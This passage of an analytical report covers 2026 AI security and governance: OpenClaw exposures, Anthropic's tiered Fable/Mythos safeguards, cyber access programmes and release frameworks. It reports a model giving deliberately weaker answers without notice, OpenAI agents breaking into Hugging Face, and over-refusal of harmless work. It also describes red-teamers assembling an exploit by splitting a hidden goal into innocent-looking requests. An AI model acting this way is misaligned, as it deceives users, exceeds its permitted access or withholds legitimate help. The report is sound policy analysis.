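OpenClaw is an agent that people run on their own machines and instruct through messaging apps. It puts more at stake because it may have access to its owner's files and accounts. *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports that Censys found 21,639 copies on the internet on 31 January 2026 by searching for the title of the agent's control page. SecurityScorecard, a security company, soon counted 40,214 at 28,663 internet addresses and judged 63% of them vulnerable, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*.

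By late March, estimates of how many copies faced the internet differed widely. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying AI agents, cites reports of more than 500,000, about 15,000 of them open to attack through known flaws. Censys confirmed 63,070 on 31 March, according to longform.social, which attributes such gaps to differences in method and timing. A control page that scanners can see may still require a password, so none of these totals measures how many agents a stranger could take over.

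The sources also disagree about OpenClaw's default. Censys says it accepts only local connections, while Techzine, reporting SecurityScorecard's findings, says it listens on every network connection, including the public internet. *ASTELD* agrees with Censys about the intended design and attributes the exposure to cloud installations, deliberate choices and errors in configuring Docker, a tool for packaging software.

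*Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* found that 98.6% of 17,470 copies were on cloud hosting services and inferred that most owners had installed them on servers on purpose. That fits Censys's account but does not prove it, because home routers usually block uninvited connections, so even a careless default would show up mainly in the cloud. Either way, a default meant for a laptop did not protect people who moved the software to a server.

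In OpenClaw, unsafe permissions have caused more reported problems than prompt injection. *Then there is prompt injection, a malicious email,* (2026) classified the weaknesses in security reports from users and researchers. Access control failures, including permissive defaults, made up 35.3%, exposed data and servers 18.4%, and injection 16.7%. One user who had connected the agent to Discord and Telegram found it sending messages on Discord and Instagram without permission. These shares partly reflect what people notice, and a successful injection can be much harder to spot than an unauthorized message.

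Techzine reports that by 29 January OpenClaw's developers had fixed the flaws SecurityScorecard described, but most of the copies SecurityScorecard found were still on older versions.

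## How do the public and restricted versions of one model differ?

Anyone who runs an agent on their own machine can loosen its settings, but the provider of a hosted model can decide who may loosen which settings. Anthropic and OpenAI did this in 2026 with their most capable models.

Anthropic's public Claude Fable and restricted Claude Mythos have identical weights, so Fable has every ability that Mythos has. Only the safeguards keep most users from using some of those abilities.

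### What happens to a risky request

Fable's classifiers check for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for signs of distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a competing model. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the flagged requests, and the user saw a notice. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

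In version 5.1, which Anthropic released on 1 September, the cyber check has two stages. A probe monitors the model's internal activity in all traffic and flags anything that seems related to cybersecurity. A separate AI model then examines only the flagged traffic, and both results determine whether the system blocks the conversation.

Answering with a weaker model is more useful than refusing, but it is safe only if that model is much less dangerous. In one of Anthropic's tests, models had to turn known crashes in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, without the browser's other protections in place. Mythos 5.1 succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts and Opus 5, a less capable model, in 131. Fable 5.1's classifiers fired consistently in all the cyber capability tests, so Anthropic concluded that Fable is almost exactly as capable as Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks.

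Mythos also has limits. With the extra safeguards off, the model behind both 5.1 versions still responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests across 16 policy areas. Approval in one field does not remove the safeguards in the other, so a security tester approved to use Mythos cannot use it for advanced virology.

The biology classifier was the least precise at launch and flagged almost every biology question. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Scientists developed it by isolating components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash, and a classifier could easily mistake such work for an attempt to make a poison. Anthropic chose the broad block because a more precise one would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months.

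### From version 5 to version 5.2

Between June and November, Anthropic narrowed what it blocks for the public and let more people apply for Mythos.

| 2026 | Fable, for everyone | Mythos, for approved users |
|---|---|---|
| June, version 5 | Opus 4.8 answers most biology questions and a wide range of cyber requests | Open to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access programme for defenders |
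| August | Biology questions go to a weaker model about 85% less often, and that model is now Opus 5 | Business customers can have Mythos scan their code without using it directly |
| September, version 5.1 | Users may search source code for vulnerabilities | The first life-science organisations join |
| October | No change to the rules | Security teams and independent researchers can apply |
| November, version 5.2 | The price falls by a fifth | The price falls by a fifth |

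Anthropic restored Fable 5 after the June suspension with a new classifier. The company acknowledged in *Redeploying Fable 5* that the classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Version 5.1 partly reversed this increase. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session.

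In version 5.1, Fable may also look for flaws in source code, the text that programmers write, because defenders usually have it. It is not allowed to search compiled programs, the form in which companies ship software, because attackers often have nothing else. The rule is crude, because a hospital that wants to check a program it bought has only the compiled form, and an attacker can read the source code of any open-source project.

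The basic design has stayed the same through every update. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the November versions as one model whose safeguards differ mainly in biology and cybersecurity. Anthropic now charges $8 per million input tokens for either version, down from $10.

### Who can get fewer safeguards

CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* described OpenAI's programme as more open than Anthropic's but "still carefully gated". Daybreak refers to both a set of security products and the scheme for approving users, which OpenAI calls Trusted Access for Cyber. The table compares Daybreak's two tiers with the three in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), as of autumn 2026.

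| Tier | Who may apply | Main checks and conditions | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense | Organisations and individuals on paid plans | Proof of identity or business registration, a description of the work, secure sign-in | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities |
| Anthropic: Red Team | Organisations, up to 75 users | Evidence of professional testing, background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic | Authorised break-in tests, exploit development |
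| Anthropic: Specialized | Organisations, up to 25 users | The Red Team security controls, managed devices, a review together with the US government | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, governments and adults on paid plans | Identity, intended use and, for individuals, a physical security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and some other models |
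| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Separate approval, stronger verification and access controls | Fewer refusals on the newest models, and a specialised cyber model |

Anthropic aims to answer Defense applications in two days and Red Team applications in two weeks, but Red Team applications were taking longer in October because of high demand.

Anthropic's programme is now more permissive for individuals than OpenAI's. An independent researcher with Defense access can use Mythos 5.2 with relaxed cyber safeguards. The same person could get Daybreak Blue, but OpenAI keeps the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra for everyone without Daybreak Red. Individuals cannot normally apply for Red. The detailed tests of the first Astra used Daybreak Blue, so their results overstate what a user with only Blue can now get from that model.

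OpenAI also announced in September that it would tighten safeguards for accounts it assesses as higher risk. Its models would refuse a broader range of cyber requests from these accounts, and its monitoring would consider more of their activity at once. OpenAI gave no criteria for the assessment, so a customer who starts getting more refusals may not be able to find out why.

After approval in Daybreak, an administrator must still enable access for particular people or projects, and in the Codex app each user must also turn on a switch that is off by default. Software that sends requests to OpenAI can specify a tier. When it didn't, earlier models applied the highest tier available to the customer. From GPT-6.1 Terra onwards, OpenAI applies the standard safeguards, which is more secure because forgetting to specify a tier no longer unlocks the highest one.

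### What the safeguards cost legitimate users

The 5% figure is an average over all users. A web designer may never trigger a classifier, while a toxicologist may trigger one every day. Most flagged requests are probably harmless, because attackers are rare. Suppose one session in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifiers flag 5% of all sessions, including the malicious one. Of the 500 flagged sessions, 499 would then be harmless.

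Some blocks look absurd to users. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) reports that in April Claude Code, running an earlier model, refused to help him look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a program that tracks changes to code. Fable 5.1 blocks much less defensive coding than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5, so defenders still have reason to complain. The founder of a company that routes requests to different AI models told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions.

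The model's own training causes few refusals of harmless requests. Without the classifiers, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless but sensitive requests in Anthropic's tests when it ran without standard instructions, and 0.34% of them with the chat app's instructions. Making the classifiers more precise would therefore reduce these refusals far more than retraining the model would.

Anthropic's benchmark results give a rough estimate of how much safeguards reduce performance on unrelated work. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites the launch figures for Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in fields such as physics simulation and formal proofs. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. In a footnote, Anthropic attributed the gap to tasks on which "our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards" had intervened. None of the listed fields is cybersecurity, so this would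 be a relative loss of about 8% on work that the safeguards were not meant to affect.

The size of the loss is uncertain. Each score has a standard error of about two points, so if the errors are independent, the 5.1-point gap has a standard error of about 2.8 points and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic's footnote also implies that the test used older safeguards than customers received, so customers may lose less. On two other benchmarks, Fable scored zero on every task that triggered the safeguards, although a customer would often have received a usable answer from the weaker model.

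Falling back to a weaker model can also create a security problem. According to paddo, 21 of the 29 successful attacks in Anthropic's computer-use tests of Fable 5.1 worked on a fallback model. In a test of attacks on coding agents, every successful attack worked on a fallback model, and none of the 2,826 answers from Fable itself did any harm. The comparison is a little unfair to the older models because the classifiers send them the requests that look most dangerous. Still, a user whose harmless agent triggers a classifier may end up with weaker protection against prompt injection. Falling back to the most robust model available, even if it is not the most capable, would reduce this risk.

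In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz defends this arrangement on the grounds that customers could never have had unrestricted Mythos, so they should compare Fable with Opus. He argues that someone whose requests fall back to Opus 5% of the time is better off than someone who has only Opus. This is persuasive for most users, who can ignore Fable if they dislike it. It offers little to professional biologists, because Fable still passes questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus, and they get almost nothing from the better model unless they are admitted to the restricted programme.

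### Can someone assemble an attack from permitted answers?

Restricting the public version works only if users cannot rebuild the restricted abilities from harmless-looking pieces. Trajectory Labs tried to rebuild them with Fable 5.1 for about 74 hours, sending more than 6,500 requests. Its testers never got a complete exploit from Fable alone, but they had more success when they hid the overall goal and split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational.

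In four sessions, a second, less capable AI model helped turn the pieces into a working exploit. One of these attacks used Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021. Fable wrote several components as separate programming jobs, and the other model wrote the part that aimed the attack at its target. Anthropic replied that all four attacks needed a lot of manual work, and that it would expect weaker models to do about as well on their own. That is plausible for a famous old flaw, but it would be less reassuring for a new one, because a weaker model would have no published examples to draw on.

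### Keeping records for 30 days

A classifier that checks one request at a time will miss an attack spread over many conversations. Anthropic therefore keeps all traffic on Fable, Mythos and future models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic that arrives through other companies' cloud services. This was a significant change for businesses that had paid for a service that stored nothing. Anthropic says it uses the records only for safety, does not train models on them, logs every time an employee looks at them, and deletes them after 30 days in almost all cases. The records also help it find false alarms.

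Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* warns that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" are now closely linked, since a government can demand only the data a company has kept. Security teams' stored conversations may also be valuable to a thief, because they may describe unpatched flaws.

Under Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, eligible organisations will keep the records in cloud storage they control, but the system was not yet generally available in October. Some customers have exemptions that let them use even the restricted models for their own security work without any data retention. OpenAI treats access and retention separately, so approval for Daybreak does not include an exemption from data storage.

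Thirty-day storage is a compromise. A patient attacker could spread a project over several months, but keeping data much longer would expose honest customers to more risk from leaks and legal demands.

### Companies as gatekeepers

Anthropic and OpenAI each decide alone who gets most of these abilities. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but the programme's rules include no appeal to anyone outside the company. OpenAI considers, among other things, how far an applicant could strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, which gives it a lot of discretion.

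Anthropic and OpenAI also have commercial interests in the outcome, since both sell security products and control whether other firms can build rival products on the same models. Anthropic requires separate approval for each service that an approved firm offers to clients, and does not yet accept products that let clients prompt the model themselves. OpenAI bars approved users from extending Daybreak to customers and refers those users to a partner programme.

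Fable 5's launch showed how a safeguard can become a way to protect a developer from competitors. At first the model gave deliberately weaker answers to questions about building advanced AI, and users received no notice. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who called this "shockingly hostile". Anthropic soon changed the system so that it openly refuses such requests or passes them to a weaker model. The article still objects to the restriction and compares it to Microsoft forbidding people to write competing software on Windows.

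The providers reply that somebody has to check users, and that people who fail the check can still use the public version. This is a good answer for exploit development, because the provider runs the model and can see how people use it, but a poor one for AI development, where the provider gains from refusing access. An outside body that heard appeals would help in both cases, and it would not need to see the model's weights or the classifiers' rules.

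### Small and foreign defenders

In June this objection was largely correct, since only a small group of partners could use Mythos. The October rules admit open-source maintainers and independent bug hunters. Small companies face more obstacles at the higher tier. A testing firm without a recognised accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two testers with professional certificates and supply a recent client reference or similar evidence. These requirements are sensible ways to recognise an honest firm, but they will also exclude talented newcomers.

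Anthropic's published rules do not limit the cyber programme to Americans. But the US government helps review the highest tier, so the operator of a foreign power grid could be put off by having to describe its most sensitive systems to an American company and, in effect, to Washington. The life-science programme accepted only US organisations when it began, according to paddo.

Both companies also offer ways to benefit from these models without direct access. Anthropic argues in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) that most of the risk comes from letting a person steer the model, and that a product that returns only a suggested patch or an alert is much safer. Customers on its Enterprise plan can therefore use Mythos to scan code, and security firms are building it into their own tools. Anthropic has also added $35 million in credits for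 open-source security. OpenAI describes a similar arrangement with partner firms in *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*, and advertises $1 billion in credits for defenders on its *Daybreak* page.

This helps a small company that already buys security tools, but it helps less when the problem is unusual and a defender needs to ask follow-up questions. A list of vulnerabilities is also useful to attackers, so a scanning product is only safe if the provider can stop people from submitting someone else's code.

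### Stolen accounts

A thief who takes over an approved account gets its relaxed safeguards. Admitting more small defenders makes this more likely because it adds accounts that could be stolen. If each account has a 0.2% chance of being stolen in a year (an invented figure) and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 18% with 100 accounts and 86% with 1,000.

The providers try to make credential theft harder and stolen credentials less useful. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in without passwords and to own a physical security key, which a thief cannot copy over the internet. For its most specialised cyber model, GPT-6 Cyber, programs can connect only from network addresses that the customer has listed. Anthropic limits access keys for Defense users to seven days and will stop accepting them on 15 December 2026. If an organisation exceeds its limit on Red Team or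 Specialized users, all its workspaces lose the relaxed safeguards until it is back within the limit. Customers vouch for their own compliance with some other conditions, such as background checks.

No tier permits extortion, denial-of-service attacks or the mass destruction of data, so the model should still refuse a thief who openly asks for these. But Red Team users develop exploits legitimately, and a thief's requests for help with exploits may look much like theirs.

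A stolen account is less serious than stolen weights because the provider can shut it off, but only after someone notices the theft. Providers should therefore watch approved accounts at least as closely as public ones, and treat a sudden change of target or working hours as a reason to suspend access and call the customer.

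## How do developers decide and justify a release?

Before a provider sorts users into access tiers, it has to decide whether to release the model. The leading developers make that decision under written policies that set their capability thresholds. Each company writes its own policy and can change it. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve, including those of Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI.

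### From test results to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a new model could plausibly cross one of its capability thresholds, OpenAI takes these steps:

1. Staff run automated tests and compile the results in a Capabilities Report. A score above a preset warning level suggests that the model has crossed a threshold but does not settle the matter.
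2. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, decides whether the model has crossed it. The group can first ask for a deeper study, such as laboratory trials.
3. Staff list the ways in which the planned release could lead to severe harm. They match safeguards to each one and decide how well each safeguard must work.
4. A Safeguards Report presents the evidence that the safeguards work, the risk that remains and the known gaps.
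5. The group recommends release, asks for more tests, or proposes different conditions, such as access for fewer people.
6. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive appoints, makes the final decision and accepts the remaining risk.
7. OpenAI publishes its test results and its reasons, leaving out what it considers sensitive.

A major change to an existing product, such as publishing a model's weights, can start the process again.

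In step 5, the group asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI sets no numerical threshold for this. A stricter policy would set a required level of protection for each level of danger, and outsiders could check whether a developer had met it. For example (the figures are invented), a model that can exploit more than half of a set of browser flaws would need safeguards that withstand expert attackers for at least 500 hours.

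OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and can decide without consulting them. The only real check on a determined chief executive is the board, which can reverse a decision if the directors learn of the problem in time. The staff who gather the evidence also matter. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

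### Three policies compared

The table sets OpenAI's framework beside Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

| | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers a hold | "High" ability delays release until safeguards suffice. "Critical" ability also halts development until OpenAI has specified safeguards for that level | Two situations that depend on rivals, and only for models that can automate AI research. Otherwise the company uses its judgement | A "critical capability level" delays outside release, and sometimes risky internal use, until a review accepts the remaining risk |
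| Who decides | The chief executive or a delegate | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who can object | The board can reverse a decision, and employees can report breaches | Employees can report breaches anonymously. The board and a trust must approve if the case rests largely on the risks from rivals' models | Legal, compliance and safety reviewers can escalate concerns |
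| What outsiders learn | Tests, reasoning and safeguards for major releases | A risk report every three to six months, and an analysis of any much more capable model | Google DeepMind aims to tell governments about a serious risk that it has not contained |

On paper, OpenAI has the firmest rule for holding back a release. Anthropic gives more people a chance to object than OpenAI does. At least 200 Anthropic employees see each risk report without redactions, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, can demand an outside review. About once a year, a separate outside reviewer checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. Google DeepMind does not say who sits on its governance function, so outsiders cannot tell who is responsible for a decision. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, calls the governance section thin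 and finds that the framework still depends on internal judgement.

A company's written policies do not always predict what it will do. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back even if other developers did not, but two months later it still withheld Mythos Preview from the public.

### A model too weak to do the harm

The simplest justification for a release is that the model lacks the dangerous ability, so a jailbreak cannot unlock it. On these grounds, Google DeepMind accepts any model that stays below all of the company's capability levels. OpenAI could still make this argument in April 2025, when it wrote that even without safeguards, its most advanced models could not yet pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

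The case for release gets harder to make as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It therefore also published a report on whether the model might sabotage the company's work.

Anthropic's critics disputed the same threshold again in November, over Mythos 5.2. Under the current policy, a model crosses it in either of two cases:

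- It could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are advancing, or Anthropic expects them to advance, at double the earlier rate, and automation is a plausible cause.

Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz objected, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, possibly 3.

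That estimate doesn't settle the dispute, because of how Anthropic defines the threshold. In April the company clarified that it meant a doubling in the progress of AI capabilities, not in researchers' productivity. In July it added that steady progress would not count, even if it would have been far slower without AI tools. This definition makes sense for detecting the start of runaway self-improvement, which is Anthropic's aim. But AI could take over most of the research without ever meeting the second condition, if other sources of progress ran out at the same time.

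Once a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review if its public risk report omits important information, and its promises to delay can take effect. Anthropic itself decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Mowshowitz describes such decisions as "a function of vibes", although he thinks most of them turn out well and agrees with Anthropic that Mythos 5.2 stayed below its higher biology threshold.

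### Safeguards and the safety case

A provider whose model has a dangerous ability can argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. OpenAI's framework allows three claims about misuse: malicious users cannot get the model to help, monitoring will catch them before they do too much damage, or the people with access can be trusted. For harm that the model might cause by itself, the possible claims include that it reliably follows instructions, that overseers would stop it, and that it cannot access anything it could damage. The provider needs at least one such claim for each plausible route to severe harm.

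A safety case puts claims like these into a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of argument that AI safety cases typically use. Developers can argue that the model cannot cause a given harm (inability), that safeguards would prevent it (control), or that the model is unlikely to attempt it (alignment).

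The structure of a safety case helps reviewers find weak assumptions. Suppose a provider argues that an attacker must get past three barriers: the model's trained refusals, a classifier and later monitoring. If each barrier fails 10% of the time and the failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time. But if every attack that gets past the refusals also gets past the classifier, those two barriers count as one, and the combined failure rate is 1%. In a good safety case, the provider states the assumption of independence so that reviewers know to test it.

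Of the three companies, only Google DeepMind makes a safety case a formal condition of release, and only for models that reach a critical capability level. Its own governance function judges the case. OpenAI's Safeguards Report contains most of the same elements. Anthropic's policy calls for a "strong argument" that risk is contained, because the company found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. However, this standard is one of its recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to meet alone.

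None of the three policies lets an outside body reject the argument before a release. Anthropic's policy comes closest to independent scrutiny. When the company commissions a full external review of a risk report, the reviewers see nearly everything and publish their criticisms. They have 30 days to comment, but the company can act before they finish.

### Risk compared with what is already available

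All three companies allow for an argument from marginal risk, the risk that a new model adds to existing risk. The argument is that withholding a model achieves little if criminals can already use a rival's model with the same dangerous ability and weaker safeguards.

The companies attach different conditions. OpenAI may relax its safeguards only after confirming that a rival has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protection. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival. Anthropic requires explicit approval from its board and the trust when the argument plays a major part in a decision. Google DeepMind includes rivals' models among the factors it may consider.

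The argument is sound when anyone can already download an equally capable model, because no provider can undo that. It is weaker when developers compare their model with a hosted one, which its provider could still restrict. It also fails when every developer uses it. If five developers in turn each release a model that raises the total risk by 10%, each can call its own contribution small, yet together they raise the risk by 61%. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk against competitors could weaken standards across the industry in this way. OpenAI's rule that it must stay safer than the rival would slow this decline but not prevent it.

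### Holding back alone

Under its earlier policy, Anthropic committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other companies did. Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, ended that commitment. The company now separates what it plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot promise to follow its industry-wide recommendations if other companies don't.

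Anthropic argues that a careful company could leave the world less safe by pausing while others carry on, because society faces the combined risk from all developers. The least careful companies would then set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic describes this as a collective action problem, in which each company would accept restraint if the others did too. To solve it, Anthropic would prefer that third parties judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. It acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

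The policy still promises delays in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. If there is strong evidence that every rival with such a model can make that argument, Anthropic will wait until its own protections are at least as good. The policy makes no promise if several rivals are close behind and at least one is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

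The change divided observers. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about constraints is better, on balance, than commitments a company will not keep, and that the overall effect depends on how Anthropic applies the policy and how other companies react. Mowshowitz replies in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both can be right, because a promise the company would have abandoned under pressure was worth less than it seemed, but people who had believed it still lost something.

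The argument against pausing holds only if rivals are close behind and less careful, the company would lose influence that it couldn't regain, and that influence prevents more harm than its models add. Anthropic might be right about all of this. But every developer can make the same argument, including careless ones, and the company making it profits from accepting it. The argument is also much weaker against a delay of a few weeks, because a company that pauses for a month probably won't fall far behind, though it may if it pauses for a year.

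### How OpenAI decided to release Astra

GPT-6 Astra tested OpenAI's written commitment to hold back. On 6 August 2026, after several days of internal tests, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating for cybersecurity. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), and paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing work on its own model because of cyber risks.

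Part of the slowdown came from restrictions OpenAI had already placed on its research systems after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, attributes the slower pace to both events. The two-week training pause affected reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and OpenAI held back its largest planned training run for longer while it studied smaller ones. It is therefore impossible to say how long the framework alone would have delayed Astra.

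As part of the new safeguards, OpenAI extended its monitoring to all work in which Astra used tools. It estimated that monitoring took roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On 18 August, a significant number of research jobs were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research first in the queue.

On 28 August OpenAI restarted the large training run for future versions of Astra. On 1 September it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. At first only a small group of testers would get Astra's advanced cyber abilities, and OpenAI expected the safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work than it wanted in the long term. It released the model on 3 September, 27 days after the first announcement.

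On a literal reading, OpenAI probably followed its own framework in developing Astra. The framework requires it to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards that meet "a Critical standard". When OpenAI continued smaller-scale work on Astra in August, it had not ruled out a Critical rating, but it had not confirmed one either. For a model that may be approaching that level, the framework requires extra safeguards during development, and OpenAI added them. It had new security requirements in place by the time it confirmed the rating.

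The weak point is the standard itself. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but it worked out the requirements while the model was waiting for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was still rewriting the framework on 18 August. OpenAI thus set the standard, tested the model against it and announced that the model had passed, all within four weeks. Outside testers supplied some of the evidence but had no vote.

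The episode is still evidence that a written threshold can change what a company does. OpenAI disclosed the problem early, accepted real losses and limited the most dangerous abilities at launch. The episode also suggests that a leading developer can withstand a delay of about a month. It provides little evidence about a delay of a year, or about what OpenAI would have done if the safeguards had not been ready in September.

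### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk, the risk that a model acts against its developers' intentions, from "very low" to "low". It released Fable 5.1 to the public on 1 September.

Anthropic's policy does not require the company to hold back a model at either risk rating. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer judge whether the benefits justify the risk, and the company has to explain their conclusion in its risk report. Releasing a model after the rating rose was therefore consistent with the policy, but releasing one after a rise to "moderate" might have been consistent too.

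Ratings such as "very low" and "low" also have no probabilities attached. A move from one to the other could mean that the risk had doubled or that it had grown twentyfold, which would call for different responses. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing a less favourable rating shortly before a launch, but the rating would be more useful if the company had said beforehand which level would stop a release. In November, Anthropic still rated the risk "low" for Mythos 5.2, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed.

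### How independent raters score the policies

Stelling and colleagues, who work at or with the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' policies against 65 weighted criteria. They adapted the criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each company, they published a score, supporting quotations and suggested improvements on every criterion.

Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the shortfall with practices already in use. The gap was widest in governance, the rules on who decides and who checks, where the best existing practices would have scored 75% and the median was 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, and all twelve scored below 25%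 for defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes their decisions hard to predict.

These scores measure companies' written policies, and a company can behave better than its policy or ignore it. The raters focused more on whether a commitment existed than on how good it was. They also used demanding criteria that one of them, Siméon Campos, had helped develop, and they acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The ratings date from 2025, so they cover neither Anthropic's rewritten policy nor Google DeepMind's current one, and Anthropic may no longer rank first.

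Better drafting would fix only some of these problems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sorts the field's difficulties into three groups: questions on which scientists do not agree, AI practices that conflict with established risk management, and known good practices that companies have failed to adopt. Companies can fix problems in the third group now, such as Google DeepMind's lack of a named decision-maker. The difficulty of measuring how much AI speeds up research belongs to the first group.

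### Does the decisive moment come before release?

No release decision could have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's researchers were using models with weaker safeguards than those on its public products at the time. Later tests led OpenAI to believe that the public safeguards would have stopped the attack.

Internal use also carries a risk of sabotage that public use mostly does not, because a model working inside an AI company may help train its successor and produce the evidence about whether that successor is safe. In its policy, Anthropic identifies such internal work as where sabotage is most likely to matter in the near term. For companies whose models can automate research, it recommends controls that even the chief executive could not easily bypass.

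The timing of the most important safety decision depends on the type of harm. Criminals can misuse a hosted model only once they have access to it, so for misuse the main decision is whether to release the model. A model that might act on its own becomes dangerous when someone first gives it tools and a connection to real systems, often months before release. Theft becomes possible as soon as the weights exist. Google DeepMind's framework partly reflects these differences. It requires safeguards against misuse only for external release, but it requires a review before high-risk internal use of a model that might undermine human control or greatly accelerate AI research.

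Anthropic reviews many internal decisions after making them. Once it determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research than those it has already analysed, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The model may therefore have been in use for weeks before the public is informed. After July, OpenAI moved further towards advance checks. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes separate protections for each stage: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring for internal use, and defences against large-scale misuse after release.

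A fixed waiting period would guarantee testers time and make it harder for developers to cut testing short to meet a launch date. With a 30-day wait, for example, reviewers on Anthropic's timetable could finish before the public got the model. But any fixed number is arbitrary, and a minor update would wait as long as a major advance. Defenders would also have to wait for useful tools, and a company that followed the rule would lose ground to rivals unless they had to follow it too.

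When the waiting period starts also matters. A wait that begins after months of internal use would not have helped Hugging Face. If it begins before staff can use the model, testers will have no record of how the model behaves in ordinary work, which is some of the best evidence available. Two waits would suit the risks better. The first would be short, with tests in isolation, before the model gets tools and network access inside the company. The second, before release, would be longer and end only when outside testers have reported.

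## Does early access for defenders reduce harm?

A waiting period before release does more good if defenders can use the model in the meantime. Anthropic tried this in April 2026, when it gave Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that maintain critical software and withheld it from everyone else. The idea comes from how security researchers handle flaws in ordinary software.

### Deadlines for flaws, stages for models

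Publishing a software flaw as soon as it is found lets attackers learn of it before a patch exists, but keeping it secret gives the software's maker little reason to fix it quickly. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the maker privately and publishes the details after a deadline, typically 90 days. In 2008 Ashish Arora and two co-authors modelled this choice mathematically and found that the best deadline leaves enough time to write a patch but is short enough to make the maker act.

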